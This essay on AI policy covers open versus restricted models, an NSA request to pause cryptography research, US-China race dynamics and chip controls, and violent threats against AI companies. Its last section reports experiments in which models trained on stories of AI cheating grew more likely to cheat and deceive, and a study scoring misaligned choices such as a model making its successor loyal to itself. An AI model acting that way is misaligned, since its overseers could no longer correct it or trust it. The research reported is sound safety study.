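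That is why some American proposals would support open models rather than restrict them. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, and the Manhattan Institute wants a safe harbour (legal protection for developers who meet certain conditions). In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but not on weights that are already public.

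If the best open models stay a few months behind the best closed ones, limits on release mostly give defenders a few months' head start. That could be long enough to patch a web browser, but probably not to stockpile a vaccine.

### Who got Mythos?

Anthropic gave some organisations such a head start in April 2026. It judged Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release generally, so it gave a selected group access through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

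This was a sensible list for protecting the most people quickly, because a repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs the update. But most of the members were very large companies. Regional hospitals with their own ageing software, small banks, security start-ups and most academics could not use the model to look for flaws. Anthropic chose the members, and some of them, including Google and Amazon, were its investors.

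By November Anthropic had changed the arrangement. It released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to selected users. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The public therefore gets most of what the model can do, and the company restricts only the riskiest part. If the safeguards work, this transfers much less power than keeping the whole model from the public.

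Defenders outside those two fields are still at a disadvantage, as are people who look for software flaws on their own and have no organisation to apply through. Anthropic also decides who qualifies. It may decide fairly, but rejected applicants have no court or regulator to appeal to. Governments can also restrict who gets access, as the Trump administration did in June when it temporarily limited foreign access to Fable 5.

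### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The two labs had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency said the weaknesses were separate from the lattice cryptography results Anthropic had published on 30 November.

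The labs did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Hashim and colleagues report that the NSA meanwhile urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards, which people can take without knowing what the weaknesses are.

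Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction, had a similar problem in the 1930s. As Bostrom describes it, Szilard could explain the danger to colleagues, which would spread the idea, or not explain it, which would give them little reason to keep quiet. A small team avoids some of this problem, but it also means that hardly anyone can check how serious the weaknesses are or whether the agency is using them.

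The NSA's history gives evidence for both sides. In 1974 IBM's researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers. At the agency's request they kept it secret, but made sure the new American encryption standard could resist it. Academics didn't publish the method until about 1990, so the secret protected users for more than 15 years without their knowledge.

The agency also kept a serious flaw in Windows secret for years so that it could use the flaw. Somebody stole the tool it had built to do this and published it in April 2017. The next month, criminals used the tool to spread the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a fix in March, after the theft, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

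Secrets may also be harder to keep when AI makes the discoveries. In 1974 very few people could have found IBM's method, but when one lab's model finds a weakness today, another lab's model may be able to find it a few months later. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. She favours careful disclosure and opposes slowing the research. Her view seems right for any weakness that people can repair. If they can't repair it quickly, the NSA has a better case for a short period of secrecy, though its case for deciding alone when that period ends is much weaker.

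### Resilience or non-proliferation?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the marginal-risk paper, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should prefer resilience to non-proliferation, which means keeping powerful models away from most people. Resilience means helping society withstand misuse, for example through better software security, screening of DNA orders and pandemic preparation.

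Their objection to non-proliferation is partly practical. Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, so more people can do it, and a government that wants to stop them has to watch more people. The policy also leaves fewer suppliers, so a flaw in one model affects more of the economy. Defences against scam emails or computer viruses, on the other hand, work regardless of which model the attacker used or what country it came from.

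Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that if governments license the development of models, the few people with full access will gain enormous power over everyone else, and the most power-hungry will try hardest to join them. He compared general models to computers and to pen and paper, since nobody can guarantee that people will use them only for good. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses of models rather than their development.

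People who favour limits reply that some threats are harder to defend against than others. Amodei thinks severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage. Scientists designed a Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, but the first large trials took until late 2020, and by then well over a million people had died. A law against using a model to make a pathogen also does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack.

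Howard's comparison with pen and paper is weakest for a model that can act by itself and stronger for ordinary chatbots, where nearly all the harm depends on what the user does next. His warning about who seeks power is hard to test, but the promises that labs later changed, examined in previous sections, give some reason to take it seriously.

Resilience also costs money. The people who publish a model seldom pay for the extra security staff a hospital needs, and a poor country may not be able to afford them. Narayanan and Kapoor's policy works best if defences improve before the models spread, so a temporary limit on access could make resilience easier to achieve if somebody uses the time to improve those defences.

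### Sharing control

Some designs, such as shared control, try to reduce both dangers. In the last row of the table, requiring two of three holders to agree cut the chance of abuse from 14 per cent to 0.7 per cent. A lab could share control of its model's weights by splitting the encryption key among separate organisations, so that no executive could copy or retrain the model alone. But the organisations would have to be independent in practice, and they would sometimes act too slowly in an emergency.

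Auditors who can inspect a model's training can also find secret loyalties that might help someone stage an AI-enabled coup. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Most audits look for ways that customers could misuse a model. To address the danger from a small group of holders, auditors would also have to check how the company's executives and the government use the unrestricted version.

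Amodei worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". To restrain governments, he would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stop agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk to analyse it. He would also give anyone facing a government's legal or regulatory action access to AI at least as good as the government's. To restrain companies, he recommends regulation and bodies like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group meant to hold the company to its mission. The right to equal AI is the most interesting of these ideas because it spreads power without giving everyone a dangerous model, since defendants need good legal advice rather than help with viruses.

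Cremer and Kemp would involve the public much earlier, for instance through assemblies where ordinary citizens discuss which risks to accept. An assembly couldn't decide overnight whether to disclose a broken cipher, but it could set rules in advance for who gets access, who can appeal and how long information may be kept secret.

Labs could widen access for defenders by borrowing a practice from security researchers. Google's Project Zero normally gives a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. A lab could likewise give a new model to a broad group of defenders, including hospitals and small software projects, for a fixed period, and then release it more widely unless a regulator showed a court why the release should wait. The default at the end of the period matters because temporary measures can be extended repeatedly. Congress put expiry dates on many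 of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers, then kept renewing them for most of two decades.

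## Does talk of a decisive AI race make conflict between states more likely?

Some of the people most eager to build AGI and some of those most afraid of it agree that the first country to have it could permanently dominate all the others. A government that believes this has a reason to race, and its rivals have a reason to stop it, perhaps by force, so the belief could be dangerous even if it is false.

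### The prize that is supposed to justify a race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made the best-known version of the claim that an AI race would be decisive in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to take over AI research and make years of progress in months, producing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. A lead of a few months in AI could then become a generation's lead in weapons. Countries that had superintelligence, he wrote, would "wield complete dominance over those who don't".

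Aschenbrenner also used the claim as an argument for safety. He thought that if the United States had "a healthy lead", it could use part of that lead to make AI safe, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Dario Amodei made a similar case that October, proposing that democracies "use AI to achieve robust military superiority" while limiting their rivals' access to chips. A month later, a congressional commission recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

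Companies had found the idea useful long before. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Aschenbrenner himself started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

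According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), an AI race would be decisive only if two conditions were met. The leap in ability would have to be sudden, because rivals could match or disrupt a gradual one. The new AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by finding every submarine and mobile missile launcher. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could defeat deterrence, because he thinks countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligence. Others expect espionage to erase any lead. So far, the best labs have led one another by months without becoming dominant, but that is weak evidence about an explosion of AI research that hasn't happened yet.

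### Was China racing?

In 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that talk of a race could itself make conflict more likely and encourage countries to neglect safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since concluded that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks the real race to AGI is between American companies.

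His evidence is mostly about what the Chinese government has left out of its plans. Transformer, whose article draws on a paper he co-wrote, reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The initiative aims to get factories, hospitals and other businesses to use AI. China's top planning agency has compared AI to steam engines and electricity, which made countries richer but gave none of them permanent control. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state project to build AGI would probably require. Private spending is also much lower than in America. Zhipu, a leading Chinese lab, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

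The evidence has since become less clear. China's new five-year plan, published in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national plan, though a cautious one. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* had already argued that the state builds computing centres and expects firms like Alibaba to deliver the breakthroughs. It quotes Alibaba's chief executive calling superintelligence the ultimate goal, but a company executive's statement does not establish government policy.

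Chinese companies are now interested in AI that improves itself. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes them as trying to close the gap with Anthropic. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese labs take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. So Ó hÉigeartaigh still seems right about the Chinese state, but the difference he describes between the two countries' companies is shrinking.

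American rhetoric may have contributed to that, though Chinese engineers could also see which products were selling. An earlier arms race began with a mistake. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. The United States built 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up.

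### The Manhattan trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept the racers' premise in order to argue against racing. Suppose that superintelligence really would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know it. An American project would then threaten China's survival, and China might attack the data centres before the project was finished. America could avoid this only if one of three things were true:

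- China doesn't understand what superintelligence could do. But then China isn't racing, and America has no need to.
- America can keep the project secret. This is unlikely, because satellites can see enormous data centres and spies got secrets even out of the original Manhattan Project.
- China thinks it can win. But then the race is close, and America has no spare lead to spend on safety.

A country that built a decisive AI without being attacked could still lose control of it. AI would have to improve extremely fast to give anyone a decisive advantage, and the faster it improves, the less time there is to work out how to control it. An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. If the United States built one and kept control of it, a handful of Americans would hold that power over everyone else in the country, which could undermine the democracy they meant to defend.

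Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face what game theorists call a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Their illustrative numbers give these payoffs to one country:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

(The paper's printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the 0 and the 2, but the intended game is clear from the text.) If *p* is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9, about 11 per cent, so even quite unreliable inspections could be enough to justify it.

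The result depends heavily on the payoffs assumed. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, each country would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other would hold back. If racing alone were worth 12, because a leader expected to win safely and rule the world, no amount of trust would make restraint the better choice. Aschenbrenner's readers may well see the game that way. Katzke and Futerman have a good argument that they shouldn't, but the leaders themselves would have to believe it for a treaty to work.

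They also think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI, because the former would need the very largest data centres, though they concede that better algorithms might change this. Companies have also made the two harder to tell apart by building their most powerful models as commercial products, so the suspicious project and the civilian product may be the same thing.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more doubtful that an attack is likely. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear power over what looks like a computing project. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war. A race could make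 a crisis there more dangerous even if nobody planned to attack a data centre.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Less than two months later, Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The paper warned that rival powers might accept a serious risk of losing control of AI because they thought losing to each other was worse, and opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI.

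Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterring bids for AI dominance with a threat they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country made such a bid, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks, then attacking power supplies, and bombing data centres only as a last resort. The three think this is roughly the situation already, since data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments agree on how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

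Critics question nearly every part of the comparison with nuclear weapons. A missile launch is unmistakable, but nobody knows which training run would be decisive, or whether a rival would notice it in time. An attack on an AI project might also fail. Around 2010 a computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Iran replaced them. An AI company can keep copies of a model in several places, which is easier than keeping spare centrifuges.

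Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM a state has to attack first, based on a guess about what its rival is about to achieve. That gives both sides a reason to hide their projects and hurry. Defenders of MAIM can reply that states will consider sabotage with or without a doctrine, and that agreed limits are better than improvised ones. This is a fair argument for discussing limits, but the threat of sabotage may add little safety.

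### The chip controls

American export controls are the nearest thing to a real test of race thinking. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer, citing a WIRED investigation, traces much of the preparation to a few people who had overlapped at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and in a White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET, and also RAND, which Matheny went on to run. Amodei later campaigned for tighter controls. (Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy's successor is also its own main funder.)

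People worried about catastrophe therefore helped shape the policy, but they had powerful allies with other motives. The first Trump administration had already cut off the telecoms company Huawei and pressed the Netherlands not to sell China the most advanced chipmaking machines. Officials who wanted to slow China's army would probably have gone further anyway. The safety-minded experts may have mattered most by directing the controls at chips used to train large models.

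The American chip controls hurt China's AI developers but did not stop them from building strong models. In 2024 the founder of DeepSeek said that the embargo on advanced chips was his company's problem, and that money never had been. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the American limits. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the 2022 controls Chinese researchers shifted towards methods that need less computing power.

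The same study found that Chinese developers turned to open models. Around major American policy announcements, the number of times developers copied an open language-model project to work on it rose by 0.143 a week for Chinese-linked projects and by 0.012 for American ones. These increases are small, and new models were coming out all the time, so the pattern doesn't show that the announcements caused the shift. China had also wanted technological independence for years before 2022. Its latest plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve it, and the controls have made those measures easier for Beijing to justify.

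Chinese self-reliance in chips would also be a problem for safety advocates. Inspectors enforcing a slowdown could count advanced chips as long as a few companies outside China make nearly all of them. Chips from a Chinese supply chain would be much harder to count without Beijing's help.

The damage to trust is easier to see. On 2 December 2024 the United States tightened its export controls, and the next day China banned exports to America of gallium and germanium, metals used in making chips. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, potentially including the Taiwan Strait. The United States has also been inconsistent. It blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, allowed it again that summer, and later permitted the stronger H200 under conditions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum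 Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that it tightened the rules again just before Trump met Xi Jinping in November. These reversals give China a strong reason to build its own chips while still letting it buy some American ones.

### What shared fear has produced

Fear of losing to a rival and fear of losing control of AI affect diplomacy differently, because only the second gives both governments the same problem. The Cuban missile crisis frightened Washington and Moscow into setting up a hotline and signing a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

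Positions can change quickly. In one small example, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, wrote earlier in 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. On 20 September he met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system of AI incident alerts, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. He kept chip controls out of the discussion. Within a week both governments had announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits.

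ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American one refers to "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese one refers to "AI". The sentences announcing the channel don't define an incident, so it is unclear whether a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would count.

A hotline between governments doesn't help if officials won't answer it. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore want the two governments to make a habit of talking before a crisis.

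Trump and Xi talked again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for safety coordination and human control of AI, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Bessent told CNBC that they wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Days before the meeting, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. jacquesthibs cautions that this may be only the journal's view, and that it didn't call for slowing down.

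These agreements count against the idea that warnings about superintelligence can only push states towards war. Trump agreed to the channel even though he has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Fear of AI may not be the only reason for the agreements, however, since both leaders were also protecting a trade truce and wanted something friendly to announce.

Amodei and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want governments to explore an international slowdown. This would be much harder to agree on than warning a rival about an escaped model, which a government can do by telephone. To prove that it had slowed down, a government would have to let the rival's inspectors into its data centres, some of which might also be used by its army.

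## Can warnings of catastrophe do harm in themselves?

People who warn of an AI catastrophe may do harm even if nobody acts on what they say. Critics think their warnings can advertise the products they condemn and frighten some people into despair or violence. Some safety researchers also worry that AI systems trained on the warnings learn to behave like the machines described.

### Warnings as advertising

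Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that can't do what its makers claim, defines it as criticism that depends on hype about its target and adds to it. Suppose an advertising company claims that its software can control what people want. A critic who warns that the software is destroying free will has accepted the claim and spread it to people who would never have read the company's press release. But the software may barely work, and then the real problem is that the company is overcharging its customers.

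The paper applies this to software that supposedly reads people's emotions. If campaigners attack it as a tool of mass manipulation, they support its makers' claim that it works, and may speed up its use in areas like hiring, where a narrow ban would leave people unprotected.

Vice applied the idea to predictions that AI will kill everyone. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists what companies are supposed to gain from such predictions: their products sound powerful, investors become interested, and executives get to dominate discussions of regulation. But this is a list of arguments, and there is little evidence that the warnings bring in money.

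In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version because people might misuse it, and newspapers wrote about an AI too dangerous to release. Microsoft then invested $1 billion in OpenAI. That November, OpenAI released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The warning got the company publicity, but by Karen Hao's account, Bill Gates was won over by a demonstration of what an improved GPT-2 could do.

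Some warnings are also better advertising than others. A lab gives security companies a reason to buy its model when it says the model can find software flaws that people have missed for years, but it is describing a defect when it says the model may ignore instructions and break into other people's computers.

Warnings have also hurt the labs that issue them. In October 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that companies were growing "extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand", as Albergotti quotes him, and the White House's AI adviser publicly attacked him. Amodei's essay on slowing down prompted a lawsuit within a week. Anthropic gave up ordinary sales of Mythos Preview when it judged the model too dangerous for general release, though withholding it also attracted news coverage. Investors were not deterred when Anthropic went public two months after the essay, but they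 probably cared more about its revenue than its fears.

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) rejects the idea that warnings are a sales tactic, pointing out that Elon Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made the accusation. The donation is some evidence that he was sincere, but a sincere warning can sell a product just as well as a cynical one. The safety commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti also quotes, accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried but thinks the company still benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can work on, because this "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". If he is right, the reassuring part of the message promotes the company more than the frightening part does.

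Some of the industry's harshest critics are also tired of the charge that doomerism is advertising. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer argue that this is a dangerously inadequate way to understand AI when the American government is revoking people's visas because AI tools flagged what they said. Such tools can get people deported even if they don't work as advertised.

### How frightened are people?

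Worry about AI grew quickly and then levelled off, at least in America. The Pew Research Center found that 38 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI at the end of 2022, 52 per cent in August 2023 and 50 per cent in 2025. The rise came as the public began to discuss the risk of extinction from AI, but also as people first used ChatGPT.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Americans' pessimism about AI generally comes from more immediate concerns than extinction, such as automation at work and damage to relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues report polls in which about 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, a figure that had held steady through years of warnings. They also draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which people ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as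 a problem. Only 31 per cent were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and women and poorer people were more worried than average.

People who tell a pollster they are concerned about AI are not necessarily distressed by it. A 2023 survey by the American Psychological Association came closer to measuring distress. It found that 38 per cent of workers worried that AI might make some or all of their job obsolete. Of those workers, 64 per cent said they typically felt tense or stressed at work, compared with 38 per cent of the others. AI may not be the cause, since anxious people may worry more about everything. The survey question was also about jobs rather than catastrophe.

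The best evidence that extinction warnings themselves raise fear is Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, in which headlines carrying such warnings made people rate AI as slightly more capable of existential harm. But the average effect is a poor guide to how the few people who react most strongly respond.

### Threats and attacks

The public record of threats against AI companies is short, and the motives vary:

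| When | What happened | Motive as alleged or reported |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a warning about a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI | Opposition to superintelligence; the group said he had renounced nonviolence |
| 10 April 2026 | A man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters | Fear of extinction, according to prosecutors; the defence says he was psychotic |
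| 15 April 2026 | A man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and said that an executive was "going to be killed" | He said he had come to warn someone |
| April 2026 | A man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened employees' children online | "Punishment" for an alleged theft |
| November 2026 | A South Korean man told Claude that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters | Frustration with the chatbot's answers, apparently in jest |

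Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) report the third and fourth cases in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*. The third case ended without violence or an arrest. They also saw records showing that San Francisco police had responded to several threats against staff at the two companies. The last case comes from AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026).

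Only the attack on Altman's home has a detailed public record. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, describes surveillance video of Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, throwing the bomb at 3.37 a.m. and setting fire to the top of a gate. At about 5 a.m. he hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and, according to security staff, said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police found kerosene on him, along with a document that listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors and had a part about "our impending extinction".

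The man accused of attacking the OpenAI CEO's home with a Molotov cocktail faces federal charges of attempted damage by explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. California also charged him with two counts of attempted murder and one of attempted arson. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, according to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) says the office will treat the attack as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" that the suspect meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

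Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). A judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. No court had yet tested either account of his motive. Both could be true, because psychotic delusions often draw on what the person has been reading.

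The suspect in the attack on Sam Altman had been reading about AI risk for some time. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* quotes him as writing, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." KRDO reports that he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of an AI podcast. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of the 2024 murder of a health-insurance executive, which was unrelated to AI.

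### Are the warners responsible?

The safety organisations condemned the attack at once. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) reports that the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. The group told the Associated Press that none openly called for violence, though it had flagged one as "ambiguous". The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) calls the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible". *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that both groups said the suspect had never been a member.

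The man in the earlier case, Sam Kirchner, was a co-founder of Stop AI. The group said that he had assaulted a member who refused him access to its funds, and that the victim feared he might get a weapon and use it on AI company employees. It expelled him and told the police. He then disappeared and was still missing in April. He is not known to have attacked anyone at OpenAI, and his intentions remain unclear.

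Techdirt uses Kirchner's case to argue that AI doomerism can radicalise people, because someone who believes a chief executive is about to kill everyone could see killing him first as self-defence. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, also blamed "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified, but asked people to tone down what they say and do.

Even an obscure prediction of extinction can reach someone willing to act on it violently. In 2011 a Mexican group that feared, among other things, that self-replicating nanomachines would consume the planet sent a parcel bomb that injured two professors near Mexico City. Few people had heard a warning about nanomachines by then.

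Safety advocates reply that violence doesn't follow from the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. Killing one executive would not stop AI, because the company and its rivals would carry on, and it would discredit everyone asking for a treaty. This is correct, but it can deter only people who think clearly about consequences, and those most likely to turn violent often don't. Groups can reduce the danger by moderating their forums, as PauseAI did to some extent, and by reporting members who frighten them, as Stop AI did.

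Failing to warn people can also do harm. In March 2009 an Italian official told the people of L'Aquila that a series of small tremors posed no danger. Six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people, and relatives said that some of them had stayed indoors because of his assurance. People in L'Aquila could have slept outside, whereas someone who hears that AI may end the world can do little about it alone. That difference matters to how well a warning works. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples from studies of frightening messages, mostly about health. They found that the messages changed behaviour and did not backfire, and that they worked better when they also told people what to do.

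Trippenbach and colleagues are more pessimistic about warnings of extinction. They cite research suggesting that reminders of death make people defensive, and expect most of the public to dismiss a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". If so, critics who worry about frightening the public and campaigners who hope to persuade it both overestimate how many people the bluntest warnings affect.

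A defence of warnings about catastrophe has to rest on evidence that the danger is real and that warning people reduces it. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people on average, far more than any attack so far linked to such warnings could have killed. But without that evidence, the same calculation would justify any prediction of doom, however silly.

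### Can a model learn treachery from warnings about it?

A language model told that it is an AI assistant writes roughly what it predicts an AI assistant would write. If most of its training data about AI consists of *The Terminator*, worried newspaper articles and technical papers on deception, it may predict that an AI would lie and seek power. Safety researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

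It is well established that training a model on descriptions of a behaviour can lead it to behave that way. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on descriptions of an invented chatbot that always answered in German. When told to act as that chatbot, the models could answer in German, although they had seen no examples of it doing so. In early 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained models on documents saying that Claude often cheats to get a high score, and the models became somewhat more likely to cheat and deceive. Further training of the kind companies give their products removed the worst of this behaviour.

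Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea from the beginning of training. They built models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is tiny beside a frontier model, and trained each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models differed only in what they read about AI:

- One read ordinary web text.
- One read the same text after a filter had removed nearly everything about AI, along with hostile machines such as HAL 9000.
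- One read ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly.
- One read ordinary text plus as many documents in which they behaved well.

The researchers then asked 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Some questions covered situations described in the invented documents, and others, drawn from textbooks, did not. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer before any training as an assistant:

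| What the model read | Situations in the documents | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

The stories about AI behaving well had a very large effect, which carried over to new situations. The stories about AI behaving badly raised misalignment by only 6 points, to 51 per cent, on questions that matched the documents, and did not raise it on other questions. Random guessing would also pick the misaligned answer half the time, so 51 per cent is little evidence of a scheming model.

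Training the models as assistants complicates the result further. When Tice and colleagues also instructed them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read good stories chose badly 9 per cent of the time and the ordinary one 34 per cent. But the model that had read extra bad stories now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that a model which knows bad behaviour well may be easier to train out of it. (Bad stories added only near the end of training did leave a lasting increase.)

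The filtered model is the best evidence that existing writing about AI does harm. But the filter removed films, product reviews and cheerful news along with the warnings, so the result doesn't show that safety campaigners are to blame. The researchers acknowledge most of the experiment's other limits. They trained each kind of model only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary by chance. Choosing between two printed answers is also very different from deceiving a developer over weeks of work. And they don't know whether the effect would survive the much heavier training that frontier labs use.

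Other researchers could check at least some of this because the team published its models and data. Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip, which would cost $40,000 at $2 an hour.

### What to do about the texts

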